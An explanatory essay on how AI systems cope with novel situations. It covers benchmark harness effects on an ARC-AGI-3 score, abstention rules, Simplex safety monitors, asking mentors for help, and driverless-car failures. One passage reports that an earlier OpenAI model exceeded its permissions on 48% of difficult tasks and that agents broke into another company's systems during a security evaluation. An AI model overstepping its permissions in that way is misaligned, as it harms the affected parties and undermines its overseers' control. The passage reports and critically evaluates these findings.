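Many reports gave Astra's score as 99.9%, a figure that comes from the Provider Adapter harness rather than ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows the model each screen, passes its actions to the game and determines what it can remember from one turn to the next. With the Standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

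| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's 99.9% was widely compared with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large increase. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the reasoning and condensing the conversation had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

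The Standard harness is right for measuring progress between models, since it treats them alike. The higher score is still useful for judging what Astra can do with a good memory, and people who play the games can remember their earlier thoughts too. The table also shows that the reasoning setting made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised the score from the "low" setting upwards, though the model scored higher at "none" than at "low". Much of Astra's difficulty on the Standard harness therefore seems to have been keeping track of what it had already worked out.

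#### How Astra solved the games

On 96% of levels, Astra at its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next, in a compact shorthand it made up for the game. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

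This is stronger evidence of a working world model than the theorems provide, because Astra wrote the model down and used it to plan. To confirm that the notes guided its moves, researchers could change a note and check whether the next moves changed to match, as in the Othello experiment.

It is harder to establish how new the games were to Astra. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers could have prepared models for the benchmark's two earlier versions by having a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, then training on the solutions. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning even though the prompt hadn't mentioned it, so its training had probably included many of them. Developers could prepare models for the new games in the same way. ARC Prize keeps the test games separate from the public ones, but outsiders can't find out how many similar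 games a company has built for practice.

Still, Astra had to discover the rules of particular games during play, and it did so more efficiently than most people. Anyone who thought in early 2026 that such models can't adapt to a new environment now has good reason to reconsider. *ARC-AGI-3* argued that AI reasoning remains tied to the knowledge a model already has. Astra's result is consistent with this, but it suggests that the knowledge can be quite abstract, such as how games tend to work.

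### When mistakes are costly

A player of these games can learn by trying things. The game waits while the player thinks, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and the player can recover from a bad move with little more than a few extra actions. Some games have an undo button. A car approaching a flooded road has none of these advantages, and it can't safely drive into the water to find out how deep it is.

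Even a small risk per experiment adds up. If each exploratory action has a 1% chance of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of completing 50 actions without one is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. For 25 actions, it is about 78%. Astra's efficiency would therefore be valuable outside games too, but the score counts all actions equally, while in the world some actions are harmless and others fatal. A careful system might take ten safe measurements to avoid one dangerous experiment, which would lower its ARC-AGI-3 score. A player that recognised a game as too risky and left it alone would also get no credit.

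OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a closer test, of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The two models therefore differ greatly in at least one kind of restraint, a difference that a game score would not show.

The company designed and ran this evaluation itself, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The developers therefore knew what kind of failure to look for. Astra's 0% is evidence that they reduced a failure they had already seen, but much weaker evidence about how Astra will behave in a situation they did not anticipate.

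## What can a system do about a new situation it does not understand?

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra could experiment until it had worked out the rules. A system that has no time to experiment, or can't make sense of the results, can still decline to answer, switch to a simpler behaviour, ask for help, or search through alternatives until one works. Declining requires the least understanding of the situation, and finding an alternative that works usually requires the most.

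### Declining to answer

Suppose a photograph in the wrong album uses up 50 seconds of the animal shelter's staff time, and setting one aside uses up 10 seconds of a volunteer's time. If the classifier's most probable label is right with probability p, filing the photograph uses up 50(1 − p) seconds on average. Setting it aside uses less time when p is below 0.8. A photograph that shows a cat with probability 0.95 should go into the album, which uses up 2.5 seconds on average. At a probability of 0.7, filing it would use up 15 seconds on average, so it should go to the volunteer.

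C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the cheapest policy, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it, is

reject x if max over k of P(y = k | x) ≤ 1 − c

For the shelter, c is 10/50, or 0.2, so the system only has to determine whether the probability is above 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, it doesn't need the exact probability, because 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

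Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward teaches language models to guess. That reward amounts to setting c = 1, which makes the threshold zero, so a guess is never worse than abstaining.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. For familiar inputs, developers can check whether labels with a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and correct the probabilities if they aren't. They can't do this for kinds of input they have never collected. The shelter's classifier labelled the teapot "cat" with probability 0.999, so the expected loss from filing it seems to be 0.05 seconds, when it is actually 50 because the teapot belongs in no album. A threshold strict enough to catch the teapot would also send nearly every ordinary photograph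 to the volunteer.

The shelter could account for the chance u that a photograph shows none of its animals. The best label is then right with probability (1 − u)p, so the teapot photograph goes to the volunteer if u is at least about 20%. But someone has to estimate u, which raises the detection problem again, including the many false alarms when novel inputs are rare.

### Switching to a simple controller

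A moving car can't set the road aside for a volunteer. Engineers who build such systems often use the Simplex architecture, which *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies to systems that contain deep-learning components. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a neural network, that normally runs the system but comes with no guarantee of safety;
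- a simple safe controller for dangerous situations;
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls the states in which this is possible "recoverable". If the safe controller takes over in one of them, the system stays in recoverable states from then on. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, engineers often shrink the set of recoverable states by the most the state could change between two checks.

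A warehouse robot with a top speed of 4 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second needs up to v²/(2a) = 16/4 = 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.4 metres between checks, so at top speed the monitor should apply the brakes whenever a stationary object is less than 4.4 metres ahead. The calculation is the same for a box, a sleeping cat or an object nobody has seen before.

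The monitor predicts where the robot will end up, so it uses a world model, but that model fits on one line. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a more elaborate version for vehicles. It computes all the positions the car could soon reach, and switches to a collision-avoiding controller if they overlap with an obstacle or with positions another vehicle could reach. Both systems need sensors that register the obstacle, but they don't need to reason about what it is.

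The guarantee covers surprising behaviour by the neural network, but not every surprising event outside it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that it holds only if the safe controller and the decision module run correctly. The physical assumptions also have to be right. If spilled oil means the brakes slow the robot by only 0.5 metres per second every second, the robot needs 16 metres to stop. A monitor that waits until 4.4 metres to brake will cause a crash even though all the software works as designed.

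If engineers assumed oily floors from the start, the robot, when moving at top speed, would brake for anything within 16.4 metres, which would make full speed useless in a crowded warehouse. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes this as a general problem: switching conditions that engineers compute in advance take little computing time, but they are only as good as the calculations behind them and can become too cautious.

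Some newer designs check safety while the system is running. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that such checks can replace advance verification of the backup controller, which lets engineers use a more sophisticated backup. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The checks still depend on a model of how the aircraft move.

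#### When stopping is dangerous

A fallback also requires a safe action that somebody knows in advance. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. The engineers had to know that the danger would come from below, but they didn't have to foresee why an aircraft would be about to hit the ground.

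No single action is always safe on a road. Even stopping can be a problem, as it has been with driverless taxis. Suppose a car on a busy motorway detects an unfamiliar object ahead that could be a mattress or an empty plastic bag. Hitting the mattress would do 100 units of harm and hitting the bag none, while braking hard would do 5 on average because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The car should brake if the chance that the object is a mattress is above 5%.

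A familiarity score doesn't settle the car's choice, because the bag and the mattress may be equally unfamiliar. The car also needs information that bears on the choice, which here is only whether the object is solid. A sensor might provide some evidence of that without identifying the object.

The car could avoid more kinds of accident if it had more fallbacks, like changing lanes, slowing down gently or pulling onto the hard shoulder. But whether each added option is safe depends on another fact about the situation, such as whether the next lane is free or whether people are standing on the shoulder. If smoke fills a tunnel, stopping may be worse than driving out, unless the fire is at the exit. The argument for broader knowledge is strongest here, because the designers of a fallback choose the response in advance, and their choice is good only for the dangers they had in mind.

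### Asking someone who knows

If designers can't choose a safe action in advance, the system may be able to ask someone when the situation arises. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied whether a system can do this without asking forever. At each of T steps, their agent receives an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Some mistakes are irreparable, so the agent can't learn by trying everything.

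Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t. The chance of avoiding it throughout is the product

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

Small risks add up over many steps, so Plaut and colleagues require the agent's total extra risk, compared with always doing what the mentor does, to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help should also approach zero.

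They first proved that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe if it asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps. The inputs can fall into so many sections, each with its own safe action, that the agent has to guess in most of them, because advice about one section is useless in all the others. Each wrong guess may carry only a tiny risk, but the risks add up until catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it.

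Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The first is that advice carries over to similar inputs. Write π(x) for the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action a there. Then for any two inputs x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where L is a constant. Using the mentor's advice for x′ on x can therefore add only a small risk if the two are close. The second assumption is that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as all rules of the form "brake if an obstacle is closer than d metres". For some classes, including this one, the proof also requires that no adversary can choose the inputs exactly.

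The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor for advice at random times, and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. On other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input, and asks the mentor if not. This check is a nearest-neighbour detector much like those used for images, and it lets the agent decide when to ask without having to work out why an action is dangerous.

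The guarantee is weak when inputs have many dimensions. With n dimensions, the upper limit on the share of steps where the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the number of steps. If we ignore constants and slowly changing factors, the limit after a million steps is 10% in one dimension but 72% in ten. Reaching 10% in ten dimensions would take 10⁴² steps. A real agent might ask less often, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

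The assumption about similar inputs is also hard to satisfy. Two photographs of a junction may differ only in the few pixels that show whether the light is red or green, so L is very large if distance is measured by pixel differences. As with image detectors, someone has to supply features that place the two scenes far apart.

#### Earning a reward without irreparable mistakes

An agent can often avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but then it is useless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, therefore extended the guarantee to agents that also have to earn a reward. They give the example of the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, the agent cannot tell which is which before it chooses.

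Some earlier researchers avoided the problem by judging an agent only on what it did next. An agent in Hell therefore counted as successful, because all its remaining actions were equally good. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and may end up somewhere better. They prove that the agent's average shortfall in reward and the rate at which it asks questions can both approach zero, even if it never returns to its starting point or sees the same state twice.

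The results show that a system can cope with unfamiliar situations without understanding them if a mentor does. The guarantee depends on the mentor, who must be available, answer in time and nearly always act safely. Asking for help lets a program decide when to involve the human judge McCarthy thought it would need.

#### Learning when to ask

Experiments suggest that this decision is hard. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the trained agent tended to jump past it and keep running right. The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second program that had trained on the test levels.

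Asking helped even when the agent rarely did it. But when the agent asked because it had low confidence in its next move, it usually did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Questions asked at random moments came early enough to be useful. They worked significantly better than questions triggered by low confidence, and about as well as the best anomaly detector in the study.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the raw image and asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was on screen and never when it wasn't. The second received only the original agent's internal features. It asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges. Because running right had always been enough, the original agent had apparently never learned to represent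 the coin.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, repeated the comparison in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. They tested 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. No method performed best in more than three environments, and in several, asking the expert at random, at a tuned frequency, beat more sophisticated methods. Scores based on the agent's confidence beat an anomaly detector in 10 of the 19 environments.

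Danesh and colleagues got substantially better results in 10 environments when they trained a network on the test conditions to decide when to ask, which suggests that good timing is possible. But designers of a real system can't train it on conditions they haven't foreseen. Also, the experts in the study were programs that answered instantly and never got tired, and asking them carried a fixed penalty.

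Experts can be wrong too. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared methods for learning with an expert's help while deliberately making the expert worse, for example by adding noise to its observations. Again, no method was best throughout, and each failed under predictable conditions. How much a learner should rely on advice depended partly on how good the expert was, so the learner needs information about that too.

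### Finding a new way to act

A robot on another planet may have no one to ask for help in time. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; published in *Nature* in 2015) describes a six-legged robot that can recover from damage on its own without diagnosing the fault. Robots usually recover by diagnosing the fault and then carrying out a plan that engineers wrote for it, which fails if the diagnosis is wrong or there is no plan.

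Most of the work takes place before the robot is damaged. A computer simulates millions of ways for the intact robot to walk and sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Five possible values for each of six legs give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. The computer keeps the fastest gait it finds for each combination, producing a map of about 13,000 gaits with their predicted speeds.

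When the robot notices that it has slowed down, it repeats a short loop:

1. It selects a gait that the map predicts to be fast, or whose speed is very uncertain.
2. It tries the gait for a few seconds and measures its speed with a camera.
3. It corrects the prediction for this gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg fall too.
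4. It stops when a gait reaches more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. If the best prediction is 0.26 metres per second, a measured speed of 0.24 is enough.

In separate tests, the researchers shortened one of the robot's legs, cut the power to one, removed one, and removed two. With a standard hand-designed gait, the damaged robot walked at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. The gaits it found for itself had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, and it typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to find them. In tests with 14 kinds of joint damage, a robot arm also recovered within two minutes.

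This is good evidence that a machine can respond well to a fault nobody planned for, without general knowledge or reasoning about the cause. The machine does have a world model, since the map predicts what each gait will achieve. Without the map, the same kind of search over the 36 numbers that define a gait found nothing that worked.

The method suits this problem because the goal stays the same, the robot can measure its own success, and a failed trial takes a few seconds. A missing leg changes which gaits are fast, but the robot still needs a fast one. If the robot had slowed down because it was wading into a river, it would have searched for a faster way to wade. It would need to know what the slowdown meant before it could tell that it should turn around.

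#### Notice, assess, guide

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (Anderson and Perlis, 2005) proposes a more general procedure, the metacognitive loop. A system forms expectations about its own performance and notices when they fail. It then assesses the failure by comparing it with a list of known problems, and puts a remedy in place. If nothing on the list matches, it can ask for help, use trial and error, postpone the task, give up or ignore the problem.

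Anderson and Perlis give the example of an entrant in a driverless car race that kept trying to drive through a fence its sensors couldn't detect. A system that compared its expected movement with its actual movement would have detected that it wasn't moving, even without detecting the fence. They argue that monitoring oneself is easier than monitoring the world, because the world is too large to model completely. One of their programs took instructions about trains. When a user told it to send "the Metro" to Boston, it reported that the word was unknown and requested a definition.

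*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) tested the idea on a program that learned to collect rewards on a grid of 64 squares. Two squares held rewards or penalties, and their values suddenly changed after 10,000 moves. The standard program learned continuously, so it eventually adjusted anyway. The researchers added several versions of the loop, each reacting after three violated expectations. The table gives the reward per move after the change, as a share of the best possible, averaged over 22 different changes. Dashes mark unreported figures.

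| Reaction to the change | All 10,000 later moves | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Start learning again from nothing | 0.545 | – |
| The same, with a more sensitive alarm | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Explore much more for 2,000 moves | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Explore more, then gradually less | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Judge how serious the change is, then choose | 0.567 | – |

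Starting again helped most after large changes, such as a reward and a penalty being swapped. After small changes, such as rewards of 19 and 21 being swapped, starting again was worse than doing nothing. Extra exploration lowered the average at first but raised it later. The best version used a short list of rules to score each surprise from one to four points, and started again only if the scores of three surprises added up to more than seven.

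The improvement from 0.530 to 0.567 is modest, and the grid is a very simple world, but the comparison shows what assessing a change adds to noticing it. The assessment needed no general intelligence because only the two rewards could change, so the researchers could write down in advance what each kind of surprise meant. The loop also missed some improvements. If a penalty turned into a reward, the program kept avoiding that square and discovered the change only by chance.

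#### Games whose rules change

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested adaptation to less predictable changes in a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme defined novelty as anything that violates an assumption in an agent's model of the external world, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). The changes ranged from new objects and actions to new rules and goals. The programme aimed to measure whether agents can detect, characterise and accommodate novelty (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain*, 2023).

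*Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes a test that used the board game Monopoly. The evaluators kept the program that generated the test novelties secret so that teams couldn't prepare for them. An agent had to signal when it was confident that something had changed. The evaluators also measured how much the agent's share of wins rose or fell after the change.

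*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports an independent evaluation of one agent. In each trial, the agent played 100 games against three standard opponents, and a novelty appeared in one game and remained for the rest. The agent won 76% of its games without novelty. Across three types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, its detection scores ranged from 32% to 90%.

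Detection and recovery often didn't go together. In one hard group, the agent had a detection score of only 32% but won 82% of its games, more than before the change. That doesn't prove it adapted, because some novelties probably make the game easier or hardly affect an agent's strategy. In another hard group, its detection score was 48%, twice that of the best competing team, but it won just 29% of its games, barely more than the 25% that four equal players would average. The highest share of wins among competing teams was 43%.

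## What do driverless cars show?

Driverless taxis are the largest field test of whether machines can handle the unforeseen, because nobody limits what can happen on a public street the way evaluators limit changes to a board game. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest fleet in the United States. According to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by December 2026 and were adding about 4 million a week. At that rate, the fleet meets even very rare situations every week.

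Mistakes on the road can kill people, so companies have to report crashes to regulators, and outsiders can check some of the results. But Waymo chooses where its cars drive, changes the software often and publishes only some of its data. Because these aren't experimental conditions, it is much easier to find out how often the cars crash than why they succeed or fail.

### Fast reactions and broad knowledge

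Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. They also use detailed maps, which leave the onboard computer free to concentrate on whatever has changed, such as a detour. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes the main parts of the software:

- The *sensor fusion encoder* combines the readings from all the sensors and locates the objects around the car, quickly enough for emergencies.
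- The *driving VLM* interprets camera images. Waymo trained it using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and adapted it with its own driving data.
- The *world decoder* takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car.

The VLM is meant for rare and complicated scenes, such as Waymo's example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes may be clear, so a system that only looks for free space would drive past the flames. The VLM can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. Marcus and McCarthy wanted machines to have this kind of general knowledge, although in Waymo's design the VLM's signal is only an input to the part that drives.

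The VLM can't drive by itself. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) acknowledges that such models are "too slow for real-time control and lack sufficient spatial awareness on their own". A car at 65 miles an hour travels 29 metres in a second, so even a one-second delay could be too long if a ladder falls off the lorry in front. Waymo had already run into these limits with EMMA, a research prototype that drove with a single model built on Gemini. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* says that models like EMMA handle complicated scenes much better than older driving software, but may misjudge where an object is, overlook it or report one that isn't there.

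A separate layer of software checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break them. It has the same role as the monitor in the Simplex architecture. But Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so engineers can't prove as much about it as they can about a simple braking rule.

Waymo also practises rare events in simulation. In early 2026, it introduced a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large and varied collection of videos. An engineer describes a scene in words, and the simulator generates matching camera images and lidar readings. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a dinosaur, and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. The simulator fills in many details that the engineer never mentioned. This partly answers Smith's objection that a simulated sky contains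 a moon only if someone thought to include it, though an engineer still has to request unusual events such as the elephant.

If a car can't work out what to do, it can contact remote staff for advice. Some of them work in the Philippines, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article summarising a *Fast Company* investigation. Senator Markey's office (2026) investigated the industry and reported that the companies refused to disclose how often remote operators intervene. Waymo's driving record therefore reflects both the cars and the people who help them, and it is unclear how much the cars depend on that help.

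### How often the cars crash

After well over 100 million miles, Waymo claimed that its cars had 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers and 91% fewer with serious injuries, figures that BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quoted in December 2025. The figures depend on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with. A national average, for example, would include drunk drivers on country roads at night, where Waymo has no service.

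In the peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared the company's cars with human drivers on streets in the same cities. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Peer review let outsiders criticise the method, but the study still isn't independent of the company. The data also ends in January 2025, ten months before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so it doesn't show how safe that service is.

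Some outside evidence supports Waymo. The company's crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data reported in the *Los Angeles Times* article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, which the newspaper conducted itself. Crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had also put many more cars on the road.

The evidence about deaths is weaker. The fleet has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated with the rule of three, but their figure assumes no deaths. People have died in crashes involving a Waymo, including one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco. Waymo has also changed its software many times since the early miles.

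Crash rates leave out harm that involves no collision, such as when a car blocks an ambulance. GSMinfo reports that bus drivers in San Francisco recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo's cars. Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, estimates that hold-ups take about 20 minutes on average to resolve.

A low crash rate can also hide poor handling of unusual situations. In an invented example, human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary situations and 5 in unusual ones. A driverless car might avoid 90% of the ordinary crashes, including those caused by drunk or distracted drivers, but have three times as many of the unusual ones. It would then have 9.5 + 15 = 24.5 crashes, about 75% fewer than people. Most passengers would be safer in that car, even though it handles unusual situations worse than a person does. To find out whether real cars are like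 this, we have to look at how they fail.

### When pulling over did harm

The most serious failure of a prepared response involved Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

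Cruise told the regulator that its software had mistaken the crash for a side collision. Pulling over is often sensible after a side collision, because a car that stays in its lane may cause another crash. It was terrible here because the woman was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software's response to collisions. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

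A human driver who had just seen a pedestrian disappear in front of the car would probably have stayed still and got out to look. A car doesn't need general intelligence to stay still, since a system that keeps track of objects it can no longer see could infer that the pedestrian might be underneath. A rule to stay put after hitting a person would also have worked. But the designers of the fallback would have had to think of this case, or give the car some way to check whether pulling over was safe.

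### School buses and a power cut

Waymo has repeatedly had to correct how its cars behave in unusual traffic. The table lists five recalls it issued between December 2025 and November 2026. A recall usually means a software update, as Waymo owns the cars. The numbers for November come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Recall | Vehicles | Response |
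|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather limits and map changes at first |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway service while Waymo works on a repair |
| Police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, completed in early November 2026 |

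American drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars slowed down or stopped, but some drove on too early. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. The software had a feature to keep cars from holding up buses. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other vehicles would do, and some waiting cars then wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way.

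Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. But in Austin, Texas, a car briefly stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations it was examining had happened after the update. Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

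Anyone who knows why a school bus has stopped would see that driving on doesn't help the bus, so in that sense the software lacked understanding. But Waymo says this fault only appeared with the August release, so an earlier version had avoided it with no deeper understanding of buses.

In the same month as the school bus recall, a substation fire cut off power to more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to stop at dark traffic lights and take turns with other traffic. Many cars instead stopped in the road and waited for help, their usual response to an unclear situation. GSMinfo reports that remote staff couldn't keep up with the requests. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to move about 60 cars manually. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Another held up firefighters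 on their way to the burning substation.

Asking for help fails when every car needs it at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 cars each ask for help once a day, at random times, and each request takes two minutes of a person's time. On average, fewer than two people are busy. If all the cars ask within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 people to keep up. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds only if a mentor answers in time, and a citywide power cut can leave the whole fleet without one.

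### Floods and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that any car in the driverless fleet could do the same on faster roads. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets.

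The car had noticed the hazard but responded wrongly, so a better detector of unfamiliar inputs would not have helped. Waymo had also foreseen flooded streets as a kind of scene, since it had shown a simulated flood in its own publicity about two months earlier. As an interim remedy, it kept cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. This can prevent many accidents without improving how the software judges water, but it works only when someone predicts the flood.

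Freeway construction zones were a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

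One passenger, Elliot Slade, was riding home with his fiancée when their car sped through a construction zone with police behind it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that he remembered thinking, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential area.

Waymo stopped driving on freeways, updated the software and began to return on 25 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority. It also slowed the car when it detected a possible construction zone. Slowing down is a sensible precaution against unforeseen layouts, because the software does not have to interpret the cones with certainty first. Waymo also arranged for remote staff to give more help if a car entered a construction zone.

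### Police, crowds and a freeway ban

On 8 May 2026, a Waymo reached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it did, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward without permission and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on the recall, explains that the software did not reliably keep following an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight.

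The car had recognised the signal correctly, but it also needed to remember that an order to stop remains in force until someone cancels it. A programmer can write that rule for orders from police officers, but someone with general knowledge of orders would also apply it to a construction worker or a school crossing guard, without needing a separate rule for each.

Waymo's cars also disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to all developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency services. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said such scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" The letter named no company, but according to The Next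 Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, its details pointed to Waymo.

The construction-zone failures returned in the autumn. Waymo counted eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, after it had restricted where the cars could drive. The fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, so 11 entries in 40 days is roughly one every 2 million miles. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, because much of that driving is on ordinary streets.

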